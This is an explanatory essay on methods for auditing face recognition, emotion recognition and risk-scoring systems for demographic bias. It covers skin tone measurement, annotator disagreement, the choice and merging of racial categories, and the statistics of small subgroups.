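Instruments and software can avoid fixed categories by describing a colour with three numbers. L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. Dermatologists and computer scientists often combine two of these into the individual typology angle:

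ITA = arctan((L* − 50)/b*) × 180/π.

Suppose a person's skin has an L* of 62 and a b* of 18. The ITA is arctan(12/18) × 180/π, or 33.7°. A common convention treats angles above 28° as light skin, equivalent to Fitzpatrick types I to III, so this person counts as light. If a dimmer photograph lowers L* by five units and leaves b* unchanged, the ITA drops to 21.3° and the same person counts as dark.

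The ITA formula omits a*, the amount of red. The researchers who proposed the ITA in 1991 developed it for white skin and acknowledged that measuring other populations would require a*. Cook and colleagues add that the formula's fixed value of 50 has no theoretical basis.

Thong and colleagues propose recording lightness and hue separately. Their hue angle is

h* = arctan(b*/a*) × 180/π,

and skin above 55° counts as yellow and skin below it as red. If the person in the example has an a* of 14, the hue angle is 52.1°, on the red side. Someone with the same L* and b* but an a* of 12 has a hue angle of 56.3°, on the yellow side. Both have an ITA of 33.7°, so an audit that used only the ITA could not tell them apart.

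Measuring hue reveals gaps in the photographs that developers use. In a collection of 30,000 celebrity portraits, 74% of the faces were light and 66% were red, but only 6% were both dark and yellow. Thong and colleagues also tested the algorithm that Twitter used to crop pictures for previews, giving it 22,500 pairs of faces. The results implied that it had a 61% chance of keeping a lighter face over a darker one, and a 58% chance of keeping a redder face over a yellower one.

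Their evidence on face verification is much weaker. One system, ArcFace, correctly classified 96.8% of pairs with dark, yellow skin and 92.6% of pairs with dark, red skin. The published percentages imply groups of 124 and 161 pairs, with four errors in the first and 12 in the second. Chance could easily produce a difference that size.

Edited photographs give a better reason to measure hue. When the researchers made the skin in portraits redder, the accuracy of Microsoft's smile detector on unsmiling faces fell from 81% to 70%. The editing software sometimes also changed the background or where a person was looking, but the researchers limited this problem by comparing the edited pictures with versions that had already passed through the same software.

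Auditors who want to measure skin hue need an instrument or software, because people's ratings on the Monk scale are not very sensitive to it. A hue difference of about 32° changed ratings by one step, and the hues of all Cook and colleagues' volunteers spanned only about 45°.

### Who or what assigns the label

People who rate their own skin tone don't all use a scale in the same way. In Cook and colleagues' first experiment, White volunteers chose Monk tones about 1.2 steps lighter than Black volunteers with the same measured skin lightness did. People who saw the Monk colours on a white background also rated themselves 0.7 steps lighter than those who saw them on grey.

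A colorimeter avoids these problems, although even its readings from the left and right sides of one face differed slightly. Its main limitation is that the person has to be present and willing, so it can't be used for most of the photographs that developers test face software on.

Skin colour measured from the photograph depends partly on the camera. In 2021, John Howard and colleagues compared skin measures taken from images of Black and white volunteers with instrument readings. They found that the measured lightness of a person's skin can vary dramatically between cameras, even in similar conditions. Cook and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Howard's, later photographed eight people with three cameras on the same day. Faces from one camera had an average L* 21.7 units lower than faces from another. A drop of that size would change the ITA of the person in the worked example from 34°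 to −28°.

The difference between a person's skin colour in a picture and their actual skin tone matters for some audits but not others. Thong and colleagues deliberately measure *apparent* skin colour, the colour in the picture, because it is what the software receives, and an engineer may want that measurement. But an auditor reporting how well a product works for dark-skinned people needs their actual skin tone, because a badly exposed picture can put light-skinned people in the dark group.

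Human annotators can allow for poor exposure. Cook and colleagues asked 1,523 people to rate photographs of the same eight faces. Images from two of the cameras differed by 21.7 units, but ratings changed only as much as they would have for a real difference of two to four units.

However, the annotators' ratings also depended on race. Annotators of every race rated white people about two steps lighter on the Monk scale than Black people with the same measured lightness. Every picture of a white person had an average rating below 5, and every picture of a Black person had one above 5, although two of the Black people had skin about as light as that of two of the white people. An auditor who split these pictures at Monk tone 5 to compare error rates by skin tone would have compared them by race instead.

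Hiring more annotators would not remove a bias they all share. The estimate of how large this bias is depends on four Black and four white faces, and on only two pairs with similar lightness. Other features of those faces may have affected the estimate, since earlier research found redder lips make skin look lighter.

Experts' professional habits can affect how they judge skin tone. Before their main study, Schumann and colleagues found that dermatologists tended to judge the skin hidden under a person's clothes, as they would in a clinic. Photographers judged the visible skin and corrected for the lighting, which was what the researchers wanted.

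### How far annotators agree

Schumann and colleagues tested how well annotators agreed on 1,515 photographs of 19 people, taken in good and bad light. Five trained annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana rated every picture on the Monk scale. Within each country, the intraclass correlation for each person photographed was between 0.86 and 0.94. This statistic is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, and it falls as more of the variation in ratings comes from the annotators instead of the faces.

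The annotators' median rating was within one step of Monk's own label for 18 of the 19 people, which shows that they had learned to use the scale as Monk intended. Because Monk also judged from photographs, this agreement doesn't show that they had measured skin colour correctly.

Ratings still differed by country. In a smaller test, five professional photographers in India mostly rated one person's skin tone from 3 to 5, while five in the United States mostly rated it from 5 to 7. An auditor who split the scale in the middle could put this person in either the lighter or the darker group, depending on where they hired the annotators. For difficult photographs, Schumann and colleagues recommend at least two annotators in each of five regions, instead of the usual three in total.

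Annotators' ratings can also correlate highly even when they often differ by small amounts. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label the same 1,000 people on the Monk scale. The intraclass correlation was 0.94, but two annotators chose the same tone only 38.8% of the time and were within one tone of each other 88% of the time. These disagreements hardly matter if an audit compares people at opposite ends of the scale, but they make a separate error rate for each of the ten tones unreliable.

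The design of the labelling task also affects the labels. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, asked 165 Americans to mark the lightest and darkest tone that could fit each picture, using either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk colours as a guide. Average ratings on one scale explained 66% to 72% of the variation in average ratings on the other. Annotators agreed more about portraits than about close-ups of skin. Seeing the face may have helped them judge the lighting, or it may have suggested the person's race, in which case some of the extra agreement comes from a shared bias.

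Annotators also gave narrower ranges, a sign of greater certainty, when the scale ran from dark to light instead of light to dark. Barrett and colleagues found no significant effect of the annotators' own skin tone, but 78% of the annotators were white, so the experiment had little chance of detecting one.

Readers of an audit often can't check any of this. Barrett and colleagues reviewed 50 computer vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling process, analyzed disagreement between annotators and reported how many people had each tone. Eight did not name the scale, and seven did not make clear who had assigned the labels.

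### What skin tone software can do

Software could label millions of faces at little cost, but simple methods work badly. Schumann and colleagues averaged the skin pixels in a photograph and chose the nearest colour on the Monk scale, but the results were inaccurate even when the researchers marked the patch of skin by hand.

In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) tested several methods on 7,299 images, each labelled with one of six tones from dark to pale. Lu kept an image only if at least four of six annotators agreed on its tone. An attempt to use finer scales, including Monk's, had failed because annotators reached a consensus on fewer than 30% of the images.

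A method based on the ITA chose the right tone for 25% of the images, compared with about 17% for guessing. Five older, openly available models that accept both images and text, such as Llama 3.2, scored between 40% and 49%. Current models may do better. A classifier that Lu trained on the dataset reached 74%.

That score warrants caution because an image generator made 5,509 of the 7,299 pictures, including 92% of those in the darkest group, which had only 138 real photographs. A classifier could perform poorly on photographs of dark-skinned people even if it did well on the generated images.

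Matias and colleagues used only real photographs, 42,313 images of 3,564 people. Their classifier chose the exact Monk tone 43% of the time and came within one tone 87% of the time, close to the agreement between their human annotators. It did worse on three of the four outside test sets. On one of these, the FACET benchmark, it chose the exact tone 27% of the time and came within one tone 70% of the time.

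They also showed that having photographs of the same person in both the training and test data can inflate such scores. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the ten tones, was 90.5% when tested this way, but the same model scored 35.6% on people who were not in its training data. It had apparently learned to recognise individuals and recall their labels.

Errors in skin tone labels change an audit's result. Suppose a face system's error rate is 10% for darker-skinned people and 2% for an equal number of lighter-skinned people. If a skin tone classifier mislabels a random 15% of each group as the other, the measured error rates will be 8.8% and 3.2%, and the measured gap will shrink from 8 percentage points to 5.6. Non-random labeling errors can create a gap where none exists. If the system fails on underexposed photos of anyone, and the classifier labels underexposed faces as dark, the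 measured error rate will be higher for dark skin even if skin tone has no effect on the system's accuracy.

Auditors who use such software should therefore publish how it works and how often it is wrong. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) falls short of this. It uses skin tone values from a proprietary model to avoid bias, but omits a detailed account of the method as beyond its scope.

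### An audit of emotion recognition

Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, used skin tone as a stand-in for race, which they considered impossible to determine reliably from a picture. They tested two models that label faces with emotions such as anger or happiness, using photographs from FairFace, a collection that annotators had already labeled by apparent race. They added skin tone labels in three groups: Fitzpatrick types I and II, III and IV, and V and VI.

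They then examined 2,650 of the models' answers, looking for smiling people whom the models had labelled angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted. Among people with such a negative label, the share who were smiling was larger for darker skin. By observed race, the shares were:

| Observed race | Smiling, among those given a negative label |
|---|---|
| White | 23.4% |
| Latino | 29.8% |
| Black | 33.0% |
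| Indian | 35.2% |
| East Asian | 35.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% |

The difference from white faces was statistically significant for every group in the table except Latino people. It was also not significant for Middle Eastern faces, which are not in the table.

These figures are shares of the negative labels, not the chance that a smiling person receives one. An employer considering such software for video interviews would need to know that chance, but Khan and Stinson's sample can't directly provide it because they aimed to draw 50 faces for each combination of race and predicted emotion.

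By this measure, the models did worse on East Asian faces than on Black ones. Grouping faces by skin tone alone would have partly hidden this problem, because many East Asian people have skin as light as many white people's and would have been grouped with them. Khan and Stinson could see the problem because they also used race labels.

The three groups also make the results difficult to compare with other audits. Gender Shades separated types III and IV, which Khan and Stinson combined. They present the skin tone results as a chart and report significance tests only for race, so readers cannot regroup the results to match those in Gender Shades.

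### Eyelids, noses, lips and hair

If error rates can differ widely among light-skinned people, an auditor may need to look at features other than skin tone. In *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes*, Yucer, Tektas and colleagues (2021) audited face verification software using six traits: Fitzpatrick skin type, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair type and hair colour. They divided these traits into 21 categories.

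For most categories, the test compared people who shared the trait, using the 3,000 hardest matching pairs and the 3,000 hardest non-matching pairs from larger random samples. The accuracies are therefore lower than they would be in everyday use. They ranged from 97.0% for blonde hair to 88.3% for monolid eyes, which have no crease in the upper lid. Accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with darker skin. It was 93.8% for type VI, the darkest, but 89.9% for type IV.

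Yucer and colleagues also trained a second system on equal numbers of African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian faces. Accuracy rose for most categories, but the gap between faces with monolid eyes and those with other eye types grew from 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points. The second system used a different network design, so the training data may not be the reason.

Combining the traits produced larger differences. After dropping hair colour and merging the skin types into three pairs, Yucer and colleagues reported results for 43 groups, with accuracies from 78.9% to 96.5%. Accuracy was highest for people with skin type I or II, small lips, a narrow nose, straight hair and non-monolid eyes. It was 81.0% for people who differed only in having monolid eyes, whom an audit by skin tone alone would have placed in the same group.

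But the second group made up less than half a percent of the test set, so its figure is uncertain. The same problem affects the researchers' broader claim that their method reveals more bias, which they base on accuracy varying more between trait groups than between races. Splitting people into many small groups makes accuracy vary more between groups even if the software treats everyone alike.

Yucer and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that wide noses, full lips and monolid eyes always lower accuracy when the other traits stay the same. Among people with skin type V or VI, small lips and curly hair, accuracy was 92.2% for those with wide noses and 89.5% for those with narrow ones.

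The trait labels may also be unreliable. One annotator labelled all 11,654 people in the two datasets, spending 10 to 20 seconds on each, so there is no way to calculate how often a second annotator would have agreed. Deciding from a small photograph whether a nose is "wide" or lips are "full" seems at least as subjective as judging skin tone.

### The physiognomy objection

Hanna and colleagues' warning about physiognomy applies more strongly to an audit that records facial features than to one that records only skin tone. Race scientists measured noses and skulls to rank peoples, and a spreadsheet of nose shapes and eyelid types resembles their records. The traits are also not neutral descriptions, because Yucer and colleagues chose them for their association with race, and their annotator had experience with "morphological differences among races".

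They present their method as a way to study racial bias without exposing protected information, but it probably adds little privacy, because a column of eyelid types would identify many East Asian people almost as well as a column for race.

An auditor can answer that audits record facial traits to evaluate software, not to judge people's character as physiognomists did. If an audit finds that a system fails more often on monolid eyes, engineers can investigate why. Refusing to record the trait would leave the failure in place and make it harder to prove.

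I find no such easy answer for the labels themselves, which other people can use for other purposes.

The defence covers the audit but not later uses of its data. Yucer and colleagues published their trait labels for other researchers to use, but a company could also use them to train software that sorts passers-by. They cite a newspaper report on China's use of face recognition to profile a minority.

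Researchers disagree about how to handle this risk. Schumann and colleagues forbid anyone to train models on their photographs and do not allow anonymous access. Matias and colleagues complain that such licences hold back work on skin tone classifiers, and they released their own dataset for training as well as testing. An open dataset lets more auditors check their classifiers, but it also helps anyone who wants to build one to pick people out by skin tone.

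Emotion recognition is closer to physiognomy than the audits are, because many of its developers believe that a face reveals what a person feels. Khan and Stinson warn that a security system built on this belief could treat dark-skinned people as prone to anger. They want developers to treat expressions as signals that people choose to send. Equal error rates across groups would not settle whether faces reveal feelings, since a system could misread every group equally often.

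Careless labels can also turn trait categories back into racial ones. Barrett and colleagues found four papers that used racial terms as skin tone categories, including one that sorted people into "Caucasians", "Yellows" and "Blacks". An auditor makes a similar mistake by listing results for Fitzpatrick types V and VI in a table, then describing them in the summary as results for Black people.

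## Deciding where one group ends and the next begins

Once everyone in a test has a label, the auditor has to decide which labels to count together. The error rate of a merged group is the average of its parts' error rates, weighted by size. If the parts have n₁, n₂ and so on people, and error rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the merged rate is

r = (n₁r₁ + n₂r₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

A hypothetical face system has error rates of 2% for South Asian people, 10% for East Asian people and 5% for white people. Two auditors test it, and each reports a single error rate for all Asian people.

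| | South Asian share of the "Asian" group | "Asian" error rate | White error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 80% | 3.6% | 5% |
| Second auditor | 20% | 8.4% | 5% |

The first auditor reports that the system works better on Asian people than on white people, and the second reports the reverse. Both tested the same software and calculated the rates correctly. A third auditor, whose Asian group was 62.5% South Asian, would get an error rate of exactly 5% for that group and report no disparity. None of the three reports would show that the error rate for East Asian people is five times the rate for South Asian people.

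The same arithmetic can create the appearance of progress. If the second auditor repeated the test a year later with the first auditor's mix of people, the error rate for the Asian group would fall from 8.4% to 3.6% even if nobody had changed the software.

Auditors can make merged error rates comparable by weighting the subgroup rates to a stated population. If the error rate is 2% for South Asian people and 10% for other Asian people, auditors with different samples would both calculate 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10%, or 5.2%, for a city where 60% of Asian residents are South Asian. They can only do this if they recorded the subgroups and know the city's make-up, and the merged rate still doesn't describe either subgroup. Merging does little harm when the subgroups have similar error rates, but auditors have to examine each subgroup separately to know whether they do.

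### Where official lists come from

Auditors often start from a government list, because employers' records and population figures use it. In the United States, the list comes from Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 1977. It set out four races (American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and white) and a separate Hispanic ethnicity. The directive is meant to make race and ethnicity data comparable across federal datasets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026). The list was not designed to group people whose faces or voices are alike, and OMB (2024) calls the categories "sociopolitical constructs" that do not define race biologically or genetically.

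Official lists of racial categories have changed with politics. The 1890 census had eight categories, four of them for people of African ancestry, according to Mickel (2024) in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*. The 1960 census added "Hawaiian" and "part-Hawaiian", a year after Hawaii became a state. In 1997 OMB separated Pacific Islanders from Asians and let people choose more than one race. The 2024 revision added a Middle Eastern or North African category and moved towards a single question on race and ethnicity that allows several answers, according to NT Lakis' *OMB Delays Agencies Race and Ethnicity Action Plans to March 2027*.

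The Middle Eastern category matters to auditors because the older list counts Middle Eastern people as white, although many do not see themselves that way. If they make up 5% of a test's white group and have an error rate of 15%, while the rest of the group has a rate of 4.5%, the overall white error rate is 5.0%. A reader who sees only that overall rate has no reason to suspect that the rate for Middle Eastern people is three times as high.

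The new standard is still official, but few agencies are moving quickly to adopt it. OMB (2025) extended the compliance deadline for federal data collections by six months, to September 2029, and OMB (2026) postponed the due date for agencies' compliance plans to March 2027. The Census Bureau's *Implementation of SPD 15 in the American Community Survey* (2024) announced that this large household survey would adopt the standard in 2027. The bureau has since dropped its plan to collect better race and ethnicity data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection*.

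A draft government rule would end the US census's questions about race in 2030, after every census since 1790 had collected such data, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026). In November 2026 this was still a proposal, as was a plan to end the reports on race and sex that cover about 50 million American workers, according to Grossi's *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap* (2026). Without these figures, auditors could still calculate error rates for the people they test, but they would struggle to weight those rates to a real population or to judge whether a hiring tool's applicants resemble the workforce.

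Britain's census first asked about ethnic group in 1991. It lists finer groups under broad headings, as do the police codes in the National Physical Laboratory's tests. In England and Wales, the census moved Chinese people from "Chinese or other ethnic group" in 2001 to "Asian" in 2011. If the imaginary face system's 10% error rate applied to Chinese people, an auditor using the 2001 headings would report an error rate of 2% for Asian people. Under the 2011 headings, with Chinese people as a tenth of the group, the rate would be 2.8%.

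"Asian" also means different things in everyday British and American speech. British people tend to use it for people with roots in India, Pakistan or Bangladesh, while Americans more often mean East Asians. This could explain why the two auditors at the start of this section disagreed, if one worked in Britain and the other in the United States.

### How researchers choose their groups

Academic researchers seem to feel little obligation to follow official lists. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined 60 papers dealing with race from the field's main conference between 2018 and 2020. Only 24 named specific groups, and they used 14 different schemes, none of which exactly matched the US census list.

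The most common scheme, in 11 papers, compared Black people with white people. Three papers compared white people with everyone else, two compared Black people with everyone else, and two used skin tone. Eight papers had more than two racial groups and used nine schemes in total. All nine included Black and white people, but only seven included a Hispanic group and only five an Asian group.

Nine of the 24 papers gave a reason for their choice of categories. Some of the reasons in the sample had little to do with race. One team kept the categories of the Los Angeles City Attorney's Office because the data came that way. Another reduced race to two groups because some of the algorithms under test could not handle more. A third had no sensitive attributes in its data, so it substituted the first binary variable it found.

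Abdu and colleagues don't want everyone to use the same list of groups, since different settings can call for different ones. They worry that a researcher with several defensible schemes can pick the one that shows parity, and that readers will never see the others. Four of the papers they reviewed reported results under more than one scheme, but only one explained why. The sample covers only the first three years of one conference, so practice may have improved since.

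Mickel trained a simple model on the Broward County COMPAS records to predict who would reoffend, and published its error rates for each recorded race. Those percentages make it possible to see how the choice of group boundaries affects results from real data. The counts in this table are calculated from them.

| Recorded race | Did not reoffend | Wrongly predicted to reoffend | False positive rate |
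|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 305 | 121 | 39.7% |
| Caucasian | 243 | 37 | 15.2% |
| Hispanic | 57 | 13 | 22.8% |
| Other | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| Asian or Native American | 6 | 0 | 0% |

Comparing Black defendants with white defendants gives rates of 39.7% and 15.2%. Comparing Black defendants with everyone else gives 39.7% and 17.3%, and comparing white defendants with everyone else gives 15.2% and 35.2%. All three comparisons show a large disparity, but none of them shows the 22.8% rate for Hispanic defendants. The first leaves them out, the second puts them in a group with a rate of 17.3%, and the third puts them in a group with a rate of 35.2%.

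In the main experiment, Mickel left Black defendants out of the training set, as a developer who cared only about other groups might. The model then identified 44.4% of the white defendants who reoffended, down from 50.6%, though overall accuracy hardly changed. Some of the other differences Mickel reports involve very few people. In one version of the model, the true positive rate for Hispanic defendants rises from 42.2% to 46.7%, which is two more people out of 45.

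### Four face datasets with the same labels

Two audits may use the same group names for different kinds of people. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, checked this for four collections of photographs that researchers use to test face software for bias. Each collection has labels for Black, white, Asian and South Asian faces, which annotators mostly assigned by looking at the photographs. Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each collection to predict its labels, reasoning that the classifier would learn the annotators' habits. They then tested each classifier on the other three collections.

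| Trained on | People | Accuracy on the same collection | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The large drops for BFW and RFW probably exaggerate the disagreement. Both collections have several photographs of each person, so the same people may appear in both the training and test photographs. This kind of overlap inflated scores in Matias and colleagues' skin tone tests. FairFace and LAOFIW have only one photograph of nearly every person they include, and their classifiers lost less than five percentage points.

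A classifier could also fail on another collection because it had not been trained on similar faces, even if both sets of annotators followed the same rules. To separate the two explanations, Khan and Fu divided each collection into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement between classifiers with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On FairFace's photographs, classifiers trained on the same collection had an average kappa of 0.60, against 0.55 for classifiers trained on different collections, although those from the same collection had been trained on far fewer faces. Khan and Fu take this as a sign that the annotators' rules conflict, but the evidence is modest because the difference is small and photographs from one collection also share a style.

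Across the collections, the classifiers agreed most about Black faces, with an average kappa of 0.78, followed by Asian faces (0.73), South Asian faces (0.65) and white faces (0.62). They also disagreed about some individuals in one photograph after another, which would not happen if they were making random errors.

Khan and Fu then gathered 27 to 49 photographs from each of eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and well about Gambians (0.89). They agreed much less about Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and Balochis (0.35). Khan and Fu conclude that the collections represent each race by a stereotype, and that "Black" looks like a consistent category only because the collections include a narrow range of Black people. The samples are small, and many of the pictures show athletes or people at festivals,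 but these limitations are unlikely to fully explain such wide gaps.

If an auditor uses one of these collections, the error rate reported for "Black" people may therefore be the rate for people who look West African. A buyer in Addis Ababa should want a separate test on Ethiopians.

### Broad groups in hospital data

American hospitals often record only a patient's broad race, so Indian and Chinese patients both appear as "Asian". Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, examined whether this matters for the scores doctors use to predict how patients will fare. Their data covered about 418,000 emergency department visits, with race recorded in 26 finer groups. They tested five risk scores on three outcomes, using four measures of performance.

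The scores' performance differed significantly between finer groups within the same broad race, often by more than it differed between broad races.

Movva and colleagues also looked at why performance varied. The finer groups differed in how often the outcomes occurred, in the patients' characteristics, and in how those characteristics related to the outcomes. The last difference is the hardest for a hospital to handle, because the same reading can mean something different for an Indian patient than for a Chinese patient. The researchers want hospitals to collect and release finer race data.

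### The cost of smaller groups

Few auditors have 418,000 records to divide. In a small test, the gaps that chance produces grow with the number of groups.

Take groups of 100 people and a system with a true error rate of 5% for all of them. The measured rate in each group will typically miss the true one by

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 100) = 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points.

If a system's true error rate is 5% for every group and an auditor tests 100 people in each, the standard error of each group's measured rate is about 2.2 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest measured rates is 1.13 times the standard error with two groups, or about 2.5 points, and 3.08 times with ten groups, or about 6.7 points. Error rates ranging from 2% to 9% across ten such groups are therefore roughly what chance produces. Testing 1,000 people in each of the ten groups shrinks the expected gap to 2.1 points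 but requires 10,000 people.

For five errors among 100 people, the 95% confidence interval, or range of plausible true error rates, runs from about 2% to 11%. Two groups' intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference between the groups, though readers often take overlap to mean there is none. Suppose a system makes 20 errors among 400 people in one group and 36 among 400 in another. The intervals overlap, at roughly 3.3% to 7.6% and 6.6% to 12.2%. But the interval for the difference between the two rates runs from about 0.5 to 7.5 percentage points, which excludes zero, so the true rates probably differ. An auditor comparing groups should publish the interval for the difference.

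### Testing many pairs of groups

Ten groups make 45 pairs. If the system has the same error rate for every group and an auditor tests every pair at the usual 5% level, an average of about two tests will still show a significant difference.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With 45 pairs, a result counts only if its p-value is below about 0.11%. In groups of 100 with error rates around 5%, a gap would have to exceed about 10 points instead of 6. Less strict methods include the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows a few false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported findings.

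Any correction for multiple comparisons makes false accusations against the vendor less likely, but it also makes the audit more likely to miss real problems in some groups. Vendors can take advantage of this by adding unimportant comparisons, which makes differences in the important ones harder to establish. A sensible auditor names a few comparisons before seeing the results and corrects for those. The report can include the rest as leads to test again on new people.

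### Four people in one row

Some tables have too few people in some rows for any of this to help. *Envisage* (Agarwal and Bhrany, 2026) presents software that shows patients how their nose might look after surgery. One table covers 65 people who had various kinds of facial surgery, grouped by Monk skin tone with an automated classifier. It reports how closely the edited face resembles the original, as measured by the face recognition system ArcFace.

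| Monk tone | People | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.886 |
| 5 | 35 | 0.872 |
| 6 | 23 | 0.879 |
| 7 | 4 | 0.793 |

The remaining person had tone 8 and has no row in the table. Agarwal and Bhrany point out the drop at tone 7 and call it consistent with known problems of face recognition on darker skin. They also say, correctly, that four people are too few to support a claim. If three of the four scored 0.875, one bad image scoring 0.547 would account for the whole drop. The table also mixes eyelid surgery, nose surgery and facelifts, so the four people may have had different operations from the rest.

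They estimate that a proper test would need 25 to 40 people for each of the darker tones, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in another score, their main measure of quality. That looks too low. Their confidence interval for the main score implies that it varies between people with a standard deviation of about 0.15. Even with an exact average to compare against, the usual formula gives

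n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.05)² ≈ 70 people.

Printing the row with its count is better than leaving it out, which would hide how few dark-skinned people were in the test. But a reader who copies the 0.793 without the count of 4 will report a disparity that nobody has shown to exist.

### Borrowing information from other groups

Statisticians have a compromise between merging small groups and reporting them separately, which they call partial pooling. It moves each group's measured rate towards the overall rate, and moves small groups further because their own data are less reliable. In its simplest form,

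estimate = B × group's rate + (1 − B) × overall rate, where B = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here τ is how much true rates typically differ between groups, and s is the typical chance error in the group's measured rate. If the overall error rate is 5% and τ is 2 percentage points, a group of 100 people has an s of about 2.2 points and a B of 0.46, so a measured rate of 10% becomes an estimate of 7.3%. With 1,000 people, B is 0.89 and the same 10% becomes 9.5%. For a group of four people with one error, the measured rate of 25% becomes 5.7%.

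Estimates like these are more accurate on average, and they stop the smallest groups from always appearing at the top and bottom of the table. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* proposes a more elaborate method that uses regression to get steadier estimates for small groups.

However, partial pooling assumes that a small group probably resembles the others, and an audit may have been started because somebody suspects it doesn't. If the true error rate for that group of four is 25%, the estimate of 5.7% will hide it. The auditor also has to decide which groups to pool. Moving the estimate for a small South Asian group towards an Asian average that consists mostly of East Asians would bring back part of the error that splitting the group was meant to remove. Publishing the raw counts beside the pooled estimates lets readers see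 how much of each estimate comes from the group's own data.

### When each attribute looks fair and the combination does not

An audit can also mislead when it checks each attribute separately. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Michael Kearns and colleagues named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour a party. Their example is a classifier that gives the good outcome only to Black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, half of each racial group and half of each sex get the good outcome. Separate audits by race and sex therefore find no disparity, even though no Black woman or white man gets the good outcome.

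The same thing can happen with error rates that look more realistic. Here every group has the same number of people.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| White | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Both | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who adjusts a system until the total error rates match across race and across sex could produce this result by accident, because the totals can match even when the rates for the four subgroups differ. Gender Shades avoided this problem by reporting results for all four of its combinations of skin type and gender.

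The number of groups grows quickly as more attributes are combined. Ten attributes with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so a test of 10,000 people would average fewer than ten people per group. Kearns and colleagues proposed that an auditor define a large family of groups by simple rules and have an algorithm search for the one that the system treats worst. They proved that this search is computationally hard in the worst case, though learning algorithms can often do it well enough in practice. In a 2019 follow-up study, the team wanted to check the search exhaustively, so they cut the protected attributes to two, the percentages of white and Black people in each community, to keep the computation manageable. Abdu and colleagues cite this as an example of technical limits determining which racial groups a study covers.

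To handle small groups, their method multiplies each group's gap by its share of the population and requires the product to stay within a limit. This stops the search from flagging chance results in tiny groups, but it also allows small groups to have large gaps. With a limit of 0.5 percentage points, a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by at most one point, while a group that makes up 1% may differ by 50. Someone in the smaller group might reasonably object that the method treats even a gap that large as acceptable.

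### People labelled mixed or other

Any list of separate groups needs a rule for people who belong to more than one. Among the papers Abdu and colleagues examined, 24 used specific categories, and three of those stated their rule. One put multiracial people in a "mixed" group, one put them under "other", and one excluded them.

A hypothetical test illustrates the effect of such rules. The system makes 72 errors on 900 people who report only Black, 36 on 900 who report only white, and 24 on 200 who report both.

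| Rule for people who report both | Black error rate | White error rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8.0% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| Count them in both groups | 8.7% | 5.5% | 1.6 |
| Count them as Black | 8.7% | 4.0% | 2.2 |

A vendor would prefer the second rule and a critic would prefer the third, and either could defend the choice. Reporting the 200 people separately would help them most, because their 12% error rate is the highest in the test and is missing from the table.

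Counting people of mixed race with the minority group has a long history in the United States. Under the "one-drop rule", any Black ancestry made a person Black, and the rule served to defend slavery and segregation. Official guidance from 2000 used a similar method for the opposite purpose, telling agencies that enforce civil rights law to count someone who reported white and one minority race with the minority race. OMB withdrew that guidance as part of the 2024 revision. Software may still apply the old rule without anyone choosing it. Mickel cites research in which AI models tended to give multiracial people a minority label. An auditor who uses such a model to label photographs should check how it labels multiracial people.

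A single "mixed" group brings back the problem of merging. Someone with Black and white parents and someone with white and Japanese parents may have little in common that affects how a camera records them, and the group's error rate depends on how many people of each background the audit included.

Hispanic people can be of any race, which creates a related difficulty. If a form treats "Hispanic" as a race, as the COMPAS records do, a Black Cuban has to be recorded as either Black or Hispanic. Mickel warns that an audit will then miss failures that particularly affect Black Hispanic people. Separate questions on race and ethnicity, or a single question that accepts several answers, would record both. The auditor could then report results for Black Hispanic people as a group, if there were enough of them.

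"Other" is even harder to interpret. In the COMPAS records it may include Pacific Islanders, people of several races and anyone an official could not classify. Abdu and colleagues describe a paper that used two schemes, one with Asian and Hispanic groups and one without, and did not make clear whether people in those groups were counted as "Other" or excluded in the second. An engineer who learns that a system has a 24% error rate for "Other" does not know whose faces or records to examine. But deleting the group would remove the only evidence that the system is failing some of the people in it.

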